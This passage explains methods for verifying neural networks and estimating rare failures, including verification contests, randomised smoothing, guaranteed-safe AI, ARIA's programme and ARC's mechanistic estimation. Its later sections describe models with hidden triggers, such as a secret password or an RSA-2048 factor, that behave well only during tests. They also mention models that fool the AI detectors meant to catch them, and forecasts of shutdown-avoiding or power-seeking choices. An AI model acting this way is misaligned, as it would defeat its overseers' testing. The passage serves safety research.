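| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Rewording doesn't alter the label | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Drone controller | 275 | The drone moves towards a stable state | 68 | 12 | 0 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, but some of its specifications allow only a single pixel to change. The specifications for the transformers allow every colour value to change by up to 1/255, and their proposers had removed the easy ones. Transformers, the type of network that language models use, are also harder to verify because they multiply varying quantities together, and straight lines approximate the products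 badly. The transformers in the competition had only two or three layers.

NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one such answer. ACT reported proofs of all 200 specifications for the transformers, but the proposers had removed most cases with a known counterexample, so a faulty tool that reported every specification as proved would have got the same score.

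These verifiers are complicated programs, and users have to trust them. As a longer-term goal, Ladner and colleagues hope to require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check. Such proofs have become more important because an AI coding agent wrote the second-placed tool over two months. That tool gave no wrong answers in the competition, but users would have a better reason to trust it if a small program checked its proofs.

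Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. If an output lies very close to the limit, rounding can make a network violate a specification that the verifier proved it meets.

### From certificates to a failure probability

The ACAS Xu proofs cover whole regions of possible encounters between aircraft. They don't depend on the operational profile, which is how often each encounter occurs. Proofs this broad are possible because the networks have only five inputs and people could write rules for them. A proof about an image classifier usually covers one photograph and tiny changes to it.

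Developers can train networks to be easier to verify. One such network in the competition classified 83.5% of 10,000 small test photographs correctly. For 66.0%, the verifier could also prove that the answer stays correct if each colour value changes by at most 2/255. For another network, with a limit of 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Ordinary networks classify well over 90% of the same photographs correctly, so training networks to be easier to verify makes them much less accurate.

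Each certificate is a proof, but the 66% is an estimate from a sample, with a typical error of about half a percentage point. It applies to future photographs only if they come from the same distribution as the test set. Users could run the verifier on every new photograph, but it can prove only that small changes don't affect the label, not that the label is right.

### Certificates that rest on sampling

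A different method, randomised smoothing, makes certificates possible for large networks without bounding each neuron. The program makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common label. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved how far an image can change without changing the most likely label.

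Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and *p* the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label. If *p* is above one half, no change smaller than σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*) can alter the result. Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the area to its left. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values.

Nobody can calculate *p* exactly for a large network, so the program has to estimate it from the noisy copies, and the 3/*n* rule applies again. If 10,000 copies all get the same label, *p* is at least 0.9997 with 95% confidence, and the certified radius is 3.43σ. Using a million copies takes a hundred times as much computing but increases the radius by only about a third, to 4.53σ.

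*Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) therefore describes the certificate as a probabilistic guarantee. But this kind of sampling is much more trustworthy than testing a whole system. The program draws the noise itself from a known distribution, as Rabin's primality test draws its own bases, so the confidence level holds for every image. If 100,000 noisy copies of an image all get the same label, moving from 95% confidence to a one in a billion chance of a wrong certificate reduces the radius only from 4.01σ to 3.53σ.

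The certificate's main weakness is that it covers only small changes. Cohen and colleagues built a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, that was provably correct for 49% of the test images under changes of size less than 0.5. A change of size 0.5 could alter one colour value by half its range, or each of the roughly 150,000 colour values in a typical input by about a third of one brightness step. The certificate also doesn't show whether the label is correct. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* uses the same procedure to find regions in which a smoothed classifier always gives the same wrong answer.

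### Turning an explanation into a proof

A verifier that goes through a network neuron by neuron doesn't use an explanation of how the network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) tested whether such an explanation can make proofs shorter. They trained small transformers to output the largest number in a list, then looked for proofs that a model's accuracy is at least a certain value. Unlike a certificate for a single photograph, such a proof gives an upper limit on the failure probability.

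The simplest proof is to run the model on every possible input and count the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy, but the proof is very long. A model that takes lists of four whole numbers from 0 to 63 has 16.8 million possible inputs. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 words has 10^500 possible prompts of 100 words.

The shorter proofs use the fact that the model puts most of its attention on the largest number and then copies that number to the output. A proof can therefore group lists that have the same largest number and assume the worst case for the other numbers. For example, it might check every combination of the largest number, the last number and one other number, which is about 262,000 cases, or a sixty-fourth of the original total. The bound is lower than the true accuracy because the worst case in a group may be much worse than most of its lists.

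Gross and colleagues found that a better understanding of the model led to shorter proofs, and that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a program that takes the weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound. An advantage is that the bound is true even if the explanation is wrong, although it may then be useless.

The main obstacle was the part of the weights that nobody could explain. Suppose a hundred unexplained terms can each move a score by 0.1 in either direction. A proof has to cover the case where they all push the wrong way, which moves the score by 10. If their signs are random and independent, the score typically moves by only 1. These overestimates multiply across successive layers of weights, so three steps that each overstate the error ten times could make the final bound a thousand times too pessimistic.

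These models had a single layer, lacked several parts of an ordinary transformer, and did a task whose correct answer is easy to define. Even for these models, one part of the proof stayed about as long as before. Gross and colleagues suggest estimating the typical effect of the unexplained terms instead of assuming the worst case, but the result would no longer be a proof.

### What nobody can write down yet

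"No change of up to 1/255 in any colour value alters the label" is a complete specification, and a program can check any input and output against it. "The system does no serious harm" is incomplete because whether an output causes harm depends on what happens in the world afterwards, which nobody has defined precisely enough for a verifier.

Much can go wrong even with a much easier requirement, as the sentence classifiers in the competition show. One of them has to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, since European law requires chatbots to answer this honestly. The proposers generated rewordings of each question and used a language model to turn each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. They drew the smallest box containing all the rewordings and asked whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere inside it.

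The verifier settled every case, but its answers apply to lists of numbers rather than sentences. The box may contain lists that no sentence produces, so some of the 662 counterexamples may not matter. The box may also leave out a rewording that nobody thought of, so the 418 proofs don't guarantee that the classifier recognises the question however a user words it.

Proposals for "guaranteed safe" AI, such as Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to run only code that comes with a proof of safety, try to close this gap. Dalrymple and colleagues write in *Towards guaranteed safe AI* (2024) that such a proof requires a world model that describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification within the world model. People could then use the AI without trusting it, provided they agreed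 with the world model and the specification.

The drone controller in the competition is a small working example. Its developers trained a network that gives each state of the drone a number, like the height of a marble in a bowl. If the controller's next step always lowers the number, the drone must settle. The verifier proved that the number always falls for 68 sets of states and found violations in 12 others. But the world model was a small network that approximates a drone flying in two dimensions, so the proofs don't cover wind or a broken rotor unless somebody adds them to the model.

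Andrew Dickson made a general version of this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (August 2024). He argued that a proof is about symbols, and that biology and chemistry have no complete set of rules for deriving what will happen. Even with such rules, a verifier would need accurate data about the current state of the world, and somebody would have to keep inspecting the physical machine to confirm that it still matches the one in the proof. Engineers have known about these limits for decades, and he was puzzled that advocates of proof paid them so little attention.

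Advocates can reply that a world model doesn't have to be complete. It can give ranges instead of exact values and leave some probabilities unknown, as long as the proof covers every possibility. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's 2026 programme plan for the British research agency ARIA, proposes upper bounds on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing, which answers the complaint about demanding a failure rate of zero. The plan also includes a monitor that checks whether new observations still fit the model, and a simpler backup controller.

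The strength of the reply depends on the task. The specification for an electricity grid can require the frequency to stay between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz, and engineers have good models of generators and power lines. For an AI that talks to millions of people, the world model would have to predict how they react, and a range of predictions wide enough to be reliable would probably include disasters. A monitor helps only if its sensors detect the problem in time. Dickson therefore seems right about the most general systems, and the advocates about many narrow ones.

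### What became of ARIA's programme

ARIA's £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme was meant to demonstrate the approach. In the original plan from early 2024, researchers would show that advanced AI could run safety-critical systems with mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

In November 2025, ARIA announced that it had stopped the machine-learning part, for which it had set aside £18 million. Dalrymple, who then ran the programme, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that AI models were improving faster than he had expected. He thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway, and that he would probably have turned down all the applicants. ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems.

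By August 2026, Ammann had taken over as director, with Dalrymple as an adviser, and the £18 million had gone to tools that help AI agents write and check proofs. She concedes in her plan that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The first applications are in cybersecurity. A call for teams to build and attack verified security software closed on 1 July, and ARIA has since opened a rolling call for more such software, with a separate team to attack each finished system.

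ARIA changed the programme because of the speed of AI progress and the state of international politics, so the change isn't evidence that the original idea was technically impossible. But it does mean that nobody has demonstrated the idea. The programme now mostly uses learned code to produce designed code, which is a more modest goal with a much better record. Building a world model also takes a lot of work. To model the supply chains of drug companies, one of the programme's earlier projects interviewed more than 80 people who work in them.

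### Simple guards around learned parts

Rushby, who helped develop the probability of perfection, thinks engineers shouldn't rely on proofs about learned components at all. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, revised June 2025), Bloomfield and Rushby start from conventional critical systems, which typically need a failure rate below one in a billion demands. Testing can't show that a system is this reliable, so engineers also need a nearly complete understanding of how it works. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such an understanding infeasible for learned components, because training shapes them by trial and error on a limited set of examples. They also call guaranteed safe AI speculative.

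The ACAS Xu results are a partial exception, since a verifier can prove that a small network obeys a precise rule even if nobody understands how the network works. But the proof requires a precise rule, and nobody can write one for "recognises every pedestrian". Bloomfield and Rushby's view therefore seems right for most tasks that people give large networks.

They recommend that engineers put simpler systems around the learned part and rely on the learned part as little as possible. Suppose a network controls the heater of a chemical reactor, and a small designed circuit cuts the heater's power when the temperature gets too high. If the network can only reach the heater through this circuit, the heater can overheat the reactor only when the circuit fails. Engineers can bound the probability of that failure with the usual methods, even if they know nothing about the network.

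The engineers still need to know how often the guard has to act. Suppose hardware faults make it fail once in 100,000 demands. If it has to stop the network from overheating the reactor once a year, it will fail about once in 100,000 years. If it has to do so every minute, it will fail about five times a year. Testing can easily detect a network that makes this error every minute, but the engineers have to repeat the test whenever someone retrains the network.

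A guard for a self-driving car is much harder to build because it also has to detect what is on the road, which usually requires a learned component. The guard may then miss the same pedestrians as the main system, such as people in dark clothes at night. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using different kinds of sensors and models, restricting each to narrow conditions, and guarding the learned guards with simpler ones. This should help, but somebody has to measure how often the parts fail together, which takes as much testing as it did for programs written by separate teams.

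A designed guard can limit what a language model is able to do. For example, it can refuse any payment above £1,000 or block access to certain files, and engineers can prove that it always does so. If the model supplies a proof with its code, a proof checker can reject the code when the proof is wrong. But such guards can't determine whether a £900 payment goes to a fraudster, or whether an answer about chemistry will help someone make a poison. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that engineers also can't rely on learning from such failures when the harm is irreversible. For harms that no designed guard can recognise, any failure probability has to be based on the model's own behaviour.

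## Estimating rare failures of neural networks: sampling, extrapolation and reading the weights

A tester who runs a model *N* times learns very little about failures much rarer than one in *N*. If the model fails with probability *p*, the observed failure rate is typically off by about √(*p*/*N*), while a guess of zero, made without any runs, is off by *p*. Guessing zero is therefore more accurate than sampling when *p* is below 1/*N*. The upper bound of 3/*N* still holds after a test with no failures, but a million failure-free runs give the same bound whether the model fails once in 10 billion runs or once in 10^20.

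*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives two reasons why the difference matters. A model in use may receive far more inputs than anyone can test. The inputs may also change, so that something very rare in testing becomes common, for example because an attacker is looking for it.

Researchers have tried to do better than sampling, either by learning from runs in which the model nearly failed or by working from the numbers inside the network.

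### Extrapolating from near misses

A language model that refuses a dangerous request usually still has a small probability of answering it. A developer can often calculate this probability without waiting for such an answer, because the model computes a probability for every possible next word. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, call this the request's elicitation probability. They measured it for a small set of requests to forecast the worst case among a much larger number.

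For example, suppose a developer has seen no harmful answers, but estimates that the riskiest of 100 test requests gets one with probability 10^-6, and the riskiest of 1,000 with probability 10^-4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with every tenfold increase in requests, the riskiest of 10,000 will have a probability of about 0.2%, the riskiest of 100,000 about 1.7%, and the riskiest of a million about 6.5%.

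The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three types of curve. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type. The score −ln(−ln *p*) of the riskiest request then rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

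They tried this on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances, with 100,000 computer-generated requests for each. In the main experiment, they tested 100 to 1,000 requests and forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. They compared their method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

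| What they forecast | Line through the top ten | Bell curve through all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of requests above a chosen elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.3–4.0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer (from 1,000 test requests) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If this figure covers the same forecasts as the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of more than 3,000. A developer can't tell beforehand which forecasts those are. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

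Most of these probabilities were tiny because each referred to one exact sentence. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment that counted any answer containing a certain keyword as harmful. They predicted whether at least one request would get a harmful answer more than half the time, and 75% of these predictions were correct.

In another experiment, they gave a model 100,000 different sets of background instructions, then asked it multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. Developers most need a forecast when no instructions in the test have made the model favour the bad choice. In those cases, the error rose to 14 points, compared with 18 points for forecasts based on the bell curve.

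The method assumes that the test requests come from the same distribution as the real ones and that the top of the curve keeps its shape beyond the data. Jones and colleagues checked the second assumption over at most three orders of magnitude. They think developers could extend the line to billions of requests, but nobody has checked whether it stays straight that far.

A hidden trigger would violate the second assumption. If a model misbehaves only when the request contains a secret password, a developer who tests it without the password learns nothing about how it behaves with the password. The ten highest scores would still lie on some line, but a forecast based on that line would miss the misbehavior. A forecast of high risk is therefore much more useful than one of low risk.

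### A contest on small transformers

Wu and Hilton, both then at ARC, compared several methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. Each transformer reads a short list of tokens (words or parts of words) and outputs the next one. A "failure" meant that the model output one particular token. They drew the inputs from eight distributions, such as random Spanish words or random hexadecimal characters.

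They estimated the true probabilities by running each model about 4.3 billion times on each distribution. They then picked 256 tokens with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5 and allowed each method 65,536 runs. Ordinary sampling was almost useless because even the most common of these tokens would appear less than once on average in that many runs.

The first type of method was importance sampling, in which the tester makes failures more common and then corrects for this. Suppose an input consists of eight random digits and the model fails only if all eight are 7, which has a probability of 10^-8. If the tester draws each digit as a 7 half the time instead of a tenth of the time, the model fails in one run out of 256. Each 7 is now five times as likely as normal, so the tester counts each failure as (1/5)^8 of a failure, or 2.56 × 10^-6. Multiplying this by 1/256 gives 10^-8, the correct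 probability. A test of 65,536 runs would produce about 256 failures, enough to measure the probability to within about 6%.

The tester has to know which input tokens, such as sevens, make the network more likely to output the target token. Wu and Hilton's two programs used the network's gradients to estimate how much each change to the input would raise the target token's score. One program adjusted the probabilities of the tokens at each position separately. The other made random changes to the input, one token at a time, favouring inputs that gave the target a high score. The first did better on small models and the second on larger ones, probably because larger models' outputs depend more on combinations of tokens.

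The second type of method, activation extrapolation, can estimate the probability of a failure without finding one. The model computes a score for every token from a final list of 512 numbers, called activations. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) records this list in each run and splits it into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns the lists from 65,536 runs into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how often the target token would get the highest score.

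QLD assumes that the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. If the two parts are never both large in a real run, QLD will still combine large values of each and may count failures that can't happen. A simpler version of activation extrapolation fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

The two importance sampling methods, which are a refined form of testing, did best in this first comparison. QLD came next, followed by the bell curve, which was hardly better than always giving the same answer.

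However, importance sampling has to find inputs that fail. No known search can do this for a program that fails on one particular SHA-256 hash, even though its failure probability is as easy to estimate as in the earlier hash example. The method is also closely related to existing safety work, in which developers search for harmful inputs and train the model on them. Wu and Hilton remain interested in activation extrapolation because it might reduce failures that no such search finds.

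### How the scoring changes the ranking

Wu and Hilton scored an estimate *q* of a true probability *p* by *p*/*q* − ln(*p*/*q*) − 1, where lower is better. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, while one ten times too high scores 1.4. An estimate of zero has an infinite score, so they adjusted each method's estimates with a formula. They fitted the formula to the true probabilities of other tokens, which a developer with a real model wouldn't know.

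In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison without the adjustment. They used a scoring rule that stays finite when an estimate is zero and lets the user choose how much more heavily to penalize underestimates than overestimates. Importance sampling often found no failing input for the rarest tokens and returned zero. QLD never had this problem, but its estimates were too high, especially for the rarest tokens.

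They also tried a new method that reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. Suppose a tester starts with 1,000 lists of activations and keeps the 100 that come closest to producing the target token. The tester copies these until there are 1,000 again, then changes the copies slightly at random, rejecting any change that would leave a copy further from the target than the worst of the 100. If the lists produce the target token after six such rounds, its probability is about (1/10)^6, or one in a million.

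When Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method beat all the older ones on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, QLD did better than the new method because QLD tends to overestimate. The success of importance sampling in 2024 therefore seems to have depended partly on the adjustment.

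Overestimating a failure probability is safer than underestimating it, but QLD isn't guaranteed to overestimate, so its figures aren't upper bounds. QLD also has to assume a shape for the distribution of the activations. On hexadecimal inputs the real distribution had a different tail, and some estimates were far too low. The lowest true probabilities are also uncertain, because a token with probability 10^-9 appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

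The failures in these contests are still much simpler than real ones. A developer who feared a single token could block it, while a harmful plan may take thousands of tokens and many interactions with the outside world. Parulekar and Liu mention recent work closer to practice by Angell and colleagues (2026), who altered a model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then corrected for the change as in importance sampling. They needed far fewer runs than ordinary sampling to estimate how often the original model gives a harmful answer to a particular request.

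### Following a distribution through a network

All these methods start from actual runs of the network. ARC wants a "mechanistic" method that deduces a network's behaviour from its weights, without assuming that the network treats untested inputs like tested ones. In ARC's example, a function's structure suggests an average output of 0, but the function returns 1 on a hundred random inputs. A sampler would estimate the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator would raise its estimate only to 100 divided by the number of possible inputs, unless it was given a reason why the function returns 1. This much caution makes sense for someone who suspects that a model behaves well only during tests.

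*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes ARC's first clear success with such a method. (The Wu of the earlier contest is Gabriel Wu.) An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple network in which each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and applies a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative totals with zero. The weights here are random, as they are before training. The task is to estimate a particular network's average output from its weights when every input follows a standard bell curve.

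In a network with one hidden layer, the calculation is exact. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(3*x* + 4*y*), where *x* and *y* are independent and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Then 3*x* + 4*y* also follows a bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 9 + 16 = 25, so its standard deviation is 5. The average of the ReLU is this standard deviation divided by √(2π), which is 1.995. This calculation doesn't require running the neuron on any input, while sampling would need about 21,000 runs to get within 1% of the same number. The network's output is a weighted sum of such neurons, so its average is the same weighted sum of their averages.

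With a second hidden layer, the calculation becomes approximate. Suppose the first layer computes *a* = ReLU(*x*) and *b* = ReLU(*y*), and a neuron in the second computes ReLU(*a* − *b*). The difference *a* − *b* has mean 0 and variance 0.68. If it followed a bell curve, the neuron's average output would be 0.329, but the true average is 0.282. The difference doesn't follow a bell curve because it is exactly zero whenever *x* and *y* are both negative, which happens a quarter of the time.

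Cumulants, a series of numbers that describe a distribution, can correct part of the error. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. The third and higher orders are all zero for a bell curve, so they measure how a distribution differs from one. In this example the third is zero by symmetry, and including the fourth lowers the estimate from 0.329 to 0.313.

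Wide networks need much less correction, because the sum of many independent numbers approximately follows a bell curve. If the second-layer neuron adds up 256 independent values like *a*, half of them with a minus sign, the average output estimated from an uncorrected bell curve is off by only about 0.04%.

Cumulant propagation repeats this calculation through the whole network:

1. It starts with the cumulants of the inputs, which are known exactly.
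2. At each set of weights, it works out the cumulants of the weighted sums.
3. At each activation function, such as ReLU, it approximates the cumulants of the results, up to a chosen order *K*.
4. At the output, it returns the first cumulant, which is the estimated average.

Wu and colleagues calculate each neuron's variance more precisely than its covariances with other neurons. In a wide random network the covariances are small, so a rough formula for them adds little error, but the variances stay large however wide the network is, so the same formula would leave a large error. When they left out the more precise variance calculation and one related correction, the error stopped shrinking as the network got wider.

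### How much faster than sampling

One run of a network of width *n* takes about *n*² multiplications per layer, and sampling needs about 1/ε² runs to get a typical error of ε, so the total time grows as *n*²/ε². Wu and colleagues proved that their best algorithm needs time proportional to only *n*/ε².

The second-order version calculates all the covariances, which takes about as much computation as a fixed multiple of *n* runs. For a given depth, its squared error falls as 1/*n*², and sampling would need a number of runs proportional to *n*² to match that. The calculation's advantage over sampling therefore grows with the network's width.

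The proof covers networks of fixed depth whose activation functions are polynomials, and it requires ε² to shrink at least as fast as 1/*n*². ReLU isn't a polynomial, so the evidence for ReLU networks comes from experiments. Wu and colleagues tested networks of width 256 and checked the answers against about 17 billion runs. With two hidden layers, the best versions of their method were around 1,000 times as efficient as sampling. With four layers, they were typically 10 to 100 times as efficient, and in some cases they reached the same error with less than a hundredth of the computation.

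They also tested rare events by changing the last step so that the network outputs 1 if a value exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, which makes its average output the probability of exceeding 3. The calculation used about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. With that much computation, sampling would be useless for probabilities below about 1.8 × 10^-4. At probabilities 100 times lower than that, the calculation sometimes had a relative error below 30%, which sampling would need over six million runs to match. The calculation outperformed every other method they tried until the probability was nearly 10,000 times below sampling's limit.

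This is the strongest direct evidence so far that a calculation can beat sampling on a neural network. The event suited the method, though, because the distribution of the value in question is close to a bell curve in a wide random network, and a bell curve's tail is easy to calculate. The result is also an estimate with a small average error over random networks, not an upper bound for any particular network.

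Wu and colleagues also conjecture that the squared error grows with depth, as (*L*/*n*)^*K*, where *L* is the number of hidden layers. Doubling the depth would then multiply the squared error by eight at third order, while the error of sampling doesn't grow with depth. In their experiments with eight hidden layers, the fourth-order version was worse than sampling. For narrow networks, including more cumulants could make the estimate worse.

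The algorithms use fewer arithmetic operations than sampling. However, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the Alignment Research Center's summary of the work, says that they often take longer to run, because nobody has seriously tried to optimise them for real hardware. Wu and colleagues expect that more programming work would fix this.

ARC has since started a public contest with AIcrowd to estimate the average output of random networks with eight layers and a width of 256. The prizes are worth at least $100,000. ARC's own methods began to perform poorly at about eight layers, so the results should show how much of the depth problem is fundamental.

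Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a network. Ordinary training adjusts the weights using samples, which may not include a rare catastrophe, so the network may never learn to avoid it. Training on a calculated estimate could reduce the probability of a catastrophe that has not occurred in any run. In a first trial, a network of width 8 learned to imitate a random network of width 16, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training. Wu and colleagues suspect this is because the estimates are reliable only for random weights, and training makes the weights less random.

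### What changes when a network is trained

In a random network, no particular combination of neurons matters much, so the estimator can ignore most of the higher cumulants. Training can make one combination important, for example by producing a neuron that reacts only when four specific features appear together and that has a large influence on the output. A layer of width 256 has about 175 million sets of four neurons. An estimator can't track all such sets in a much larger network, so it has to identify the ones that training has made important.

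ARC therefore wants to give the estimator an explanation along with the weights. The explanation would be data for a program to use. It could be as long as the list of weights and just as incomprehensible to a person. ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that a good enough explanation always exists. It says that for every type of network *M* there is an estimator *G*, and for every set of weights θ there is an explanation π, at most a constant factor longer than θ, such that the following holds for every ε above zero:

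1. *G* takes at most a constant multiple of the time needed for 1/ε² runs of the network.
2. E_*c*[(*G*(θ, π, *c*, ε) − E_*x*[*M*_θ(*c*, *x*)])²] ≤ ε² × E_*c*[Var_*x*(*M*_θ(*c*, *x*))].
3. *G* is mechanistic.

Here E is an average and Var is a variance. The network's input has two parts, *c* and *x*. The estimator takes *c* and estimates the average output over all values of *x*. The right side of the inequality is the squared error that 1/ε² random runs would have. According to the principle, a mechanistic estimator with the right explanation is at least as accurate as sampling, on average over *c*, with about the same amount of computing.

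The principle would be trivial without *c*, because the explanation could contain the answer. Since *c* has many possible values, the explanation can't contain all the answers and has to describe something about how the network works. The third condition is still informal, because ARC has no exact definition of "mechanistic".

ARC illustrates the need for an explanation with a circuit that takes 100 bits. A simple analysis suggests that it outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%. Sampling can detect the difference in about 10,000 runs, even if the cause is unknown. Suppose the cause is that only the first ten bits matter, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations happen to give 1. Given this explanation, an estimator can ignore the other 90 bits and check all 1,024 combinations. If it has time for only 512, it has to assume the rest are split evenly, and it does only slightly better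 than sampling.

This is why the principle is limited to matching sampling. ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling in every case would far outperform it on highly structured networks, as in its earlier example of three independent conditions that each hold once in a million runs.

Because someone also has to find the explanation, ARC proposes a second version of the principle, in which a separate program builds up the explanation as the network learns. This program may take at most a constant multiple of the training time. If it took as long as the training, the total computation would double, which ARC considers worthwhile to avoid a catastrophe.

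ARC doesn't require the estimator to check that the explanation is true, so a wrong explanation could make the estimate wrong. In Gross and colleagues' proofs about small transformers, a wrong explanation could only make the bound weaker. ARC omits this check because training can pick out weights that behave unusually by chance, and the program that tracked the training may have no short way to prove this. The guarantee would have to come from how the program builds explanations, and would hold only on average over the random choices in training.

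### The first trained networks

ARC's simplest trained case is a network with one very wide hidden layer, in which the first set of weights is random and training changes only the second. Even here, low-order cumulants aren't enough, because training can produce weights that make the high-order ones the largest.

ARC instead approximates the network by a polynomial in its inputs. The explanation contains tables of the polynomial's coefficients, which ARC believes a program could learn alongside ordinary training. The estimator must then calculate the output's cumulants from these tables, and each cumulant is an infinite sum. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, the estimator has time to approximate each sum by brute force. For layers that are merely large, ARC was still looking for an efficient method when it described this work in 2025. It also wasn't sure that the finished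 algorithm would be faster than sampling in practice.

Real inputs are another difficulty because the questions people ask a chatbot, unlike a bell curve, have no known formula. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, ARC's Michael Winer argues that sampling is an acceptable way to learn about the inputs. Training has shaped the model to look good to people and may have taught it to deceive them, but nothing has shaped the world's questions to do either. A developer could therefore learn the distribution of inputs from samples and then calculate how the model responds to it.

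One outside critic objects that people increasingly paste one model's output into another, and that AI agents often get their inputs from other models. If so, training has shaped some of the inputs as well as the models. Sampling would still measure today's inputs correctly, but it would be harder to treat them as independent of training.

### ARC's chances

These results are very far from applying to a commercial model. Paul Christiano, who founded ARC and returned as its executive director, points out in *Returning to ARC* (August 2026) that nobody can analyse how GPT-5.6 works and predict from that how often it will solve a certain kind of maths problem. Wu and colleagues' broader conjecture implies that this should be possible, and even that one could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

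Christiano thinks ARC's plan depends on two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. He considers this very likely, and it is close to Gowers's no-coincidence principle. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon. Mathematicians have usually managed to explain the patterns they found by hand, and he hopes that computers can explain the patterns found through training. He puts the chance of this at less than even.

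Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. These goals include finding explanations automatically for trained models, handling real-world data, and answering questions that researchers can't answer by sampling. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might lower the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 19.6%. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will know within six to twelve months. He runs ARC and was recruiting for it in the same post, so his 10% estimate is more likely to be too high than too low.

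David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from late 2023 to early 2025, puts the chance that the full plan works close to zero. One of his objections is that some of what a model learns has no deeper explanation. The word "Barack" is often followed by "Obama" because of a fact about the world, and no analysis of the network could derive that fact. A program that looks for explanations has to accept such facts without explanation, or it will waste computation on them. But if it accepts too much, it may also accept the behaviour it was supposed to catch. Christiano's definition of success includes solving this problem, so he evidently thinks it matters.

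The plan also needs a way to recognise a catastrophe. ARC's basic proposal uses a detector built from other AI models, which a smarter model might learn to fool. ARC hopes to notice when an output gets a good score for an unusual reason. Winer wrote in June 2026 that he couldn't begin to say how this would work, and didn't think anyone else at ARC could either.

Matolcsi also objects that a model can choose a trigger too rare for any estimate of its probability to be useful. Suppose a model behaves well until its input contains a factor of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. A random string of the right length would be a factor about once in 10^308 tries. An ideal estimator would report this probability correctly, and a developer would conclude that the model is safe. But the model might expect to see a factor one day, when somebody has a computer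 powerful enough to find one.

Wu and Hilton suggest estimating the failure probability over a very wide range of inputs, so that every input the model might receive in use has some chance of appearing. This helps with triggers like an unusual date or an unfamiliar language. If the trigger is a factor of RSA-2048, the developer would have to make that number much more likely to appear than it would be by chance, which requires either the number or an analysis of the model that reveals what triggers the failure.
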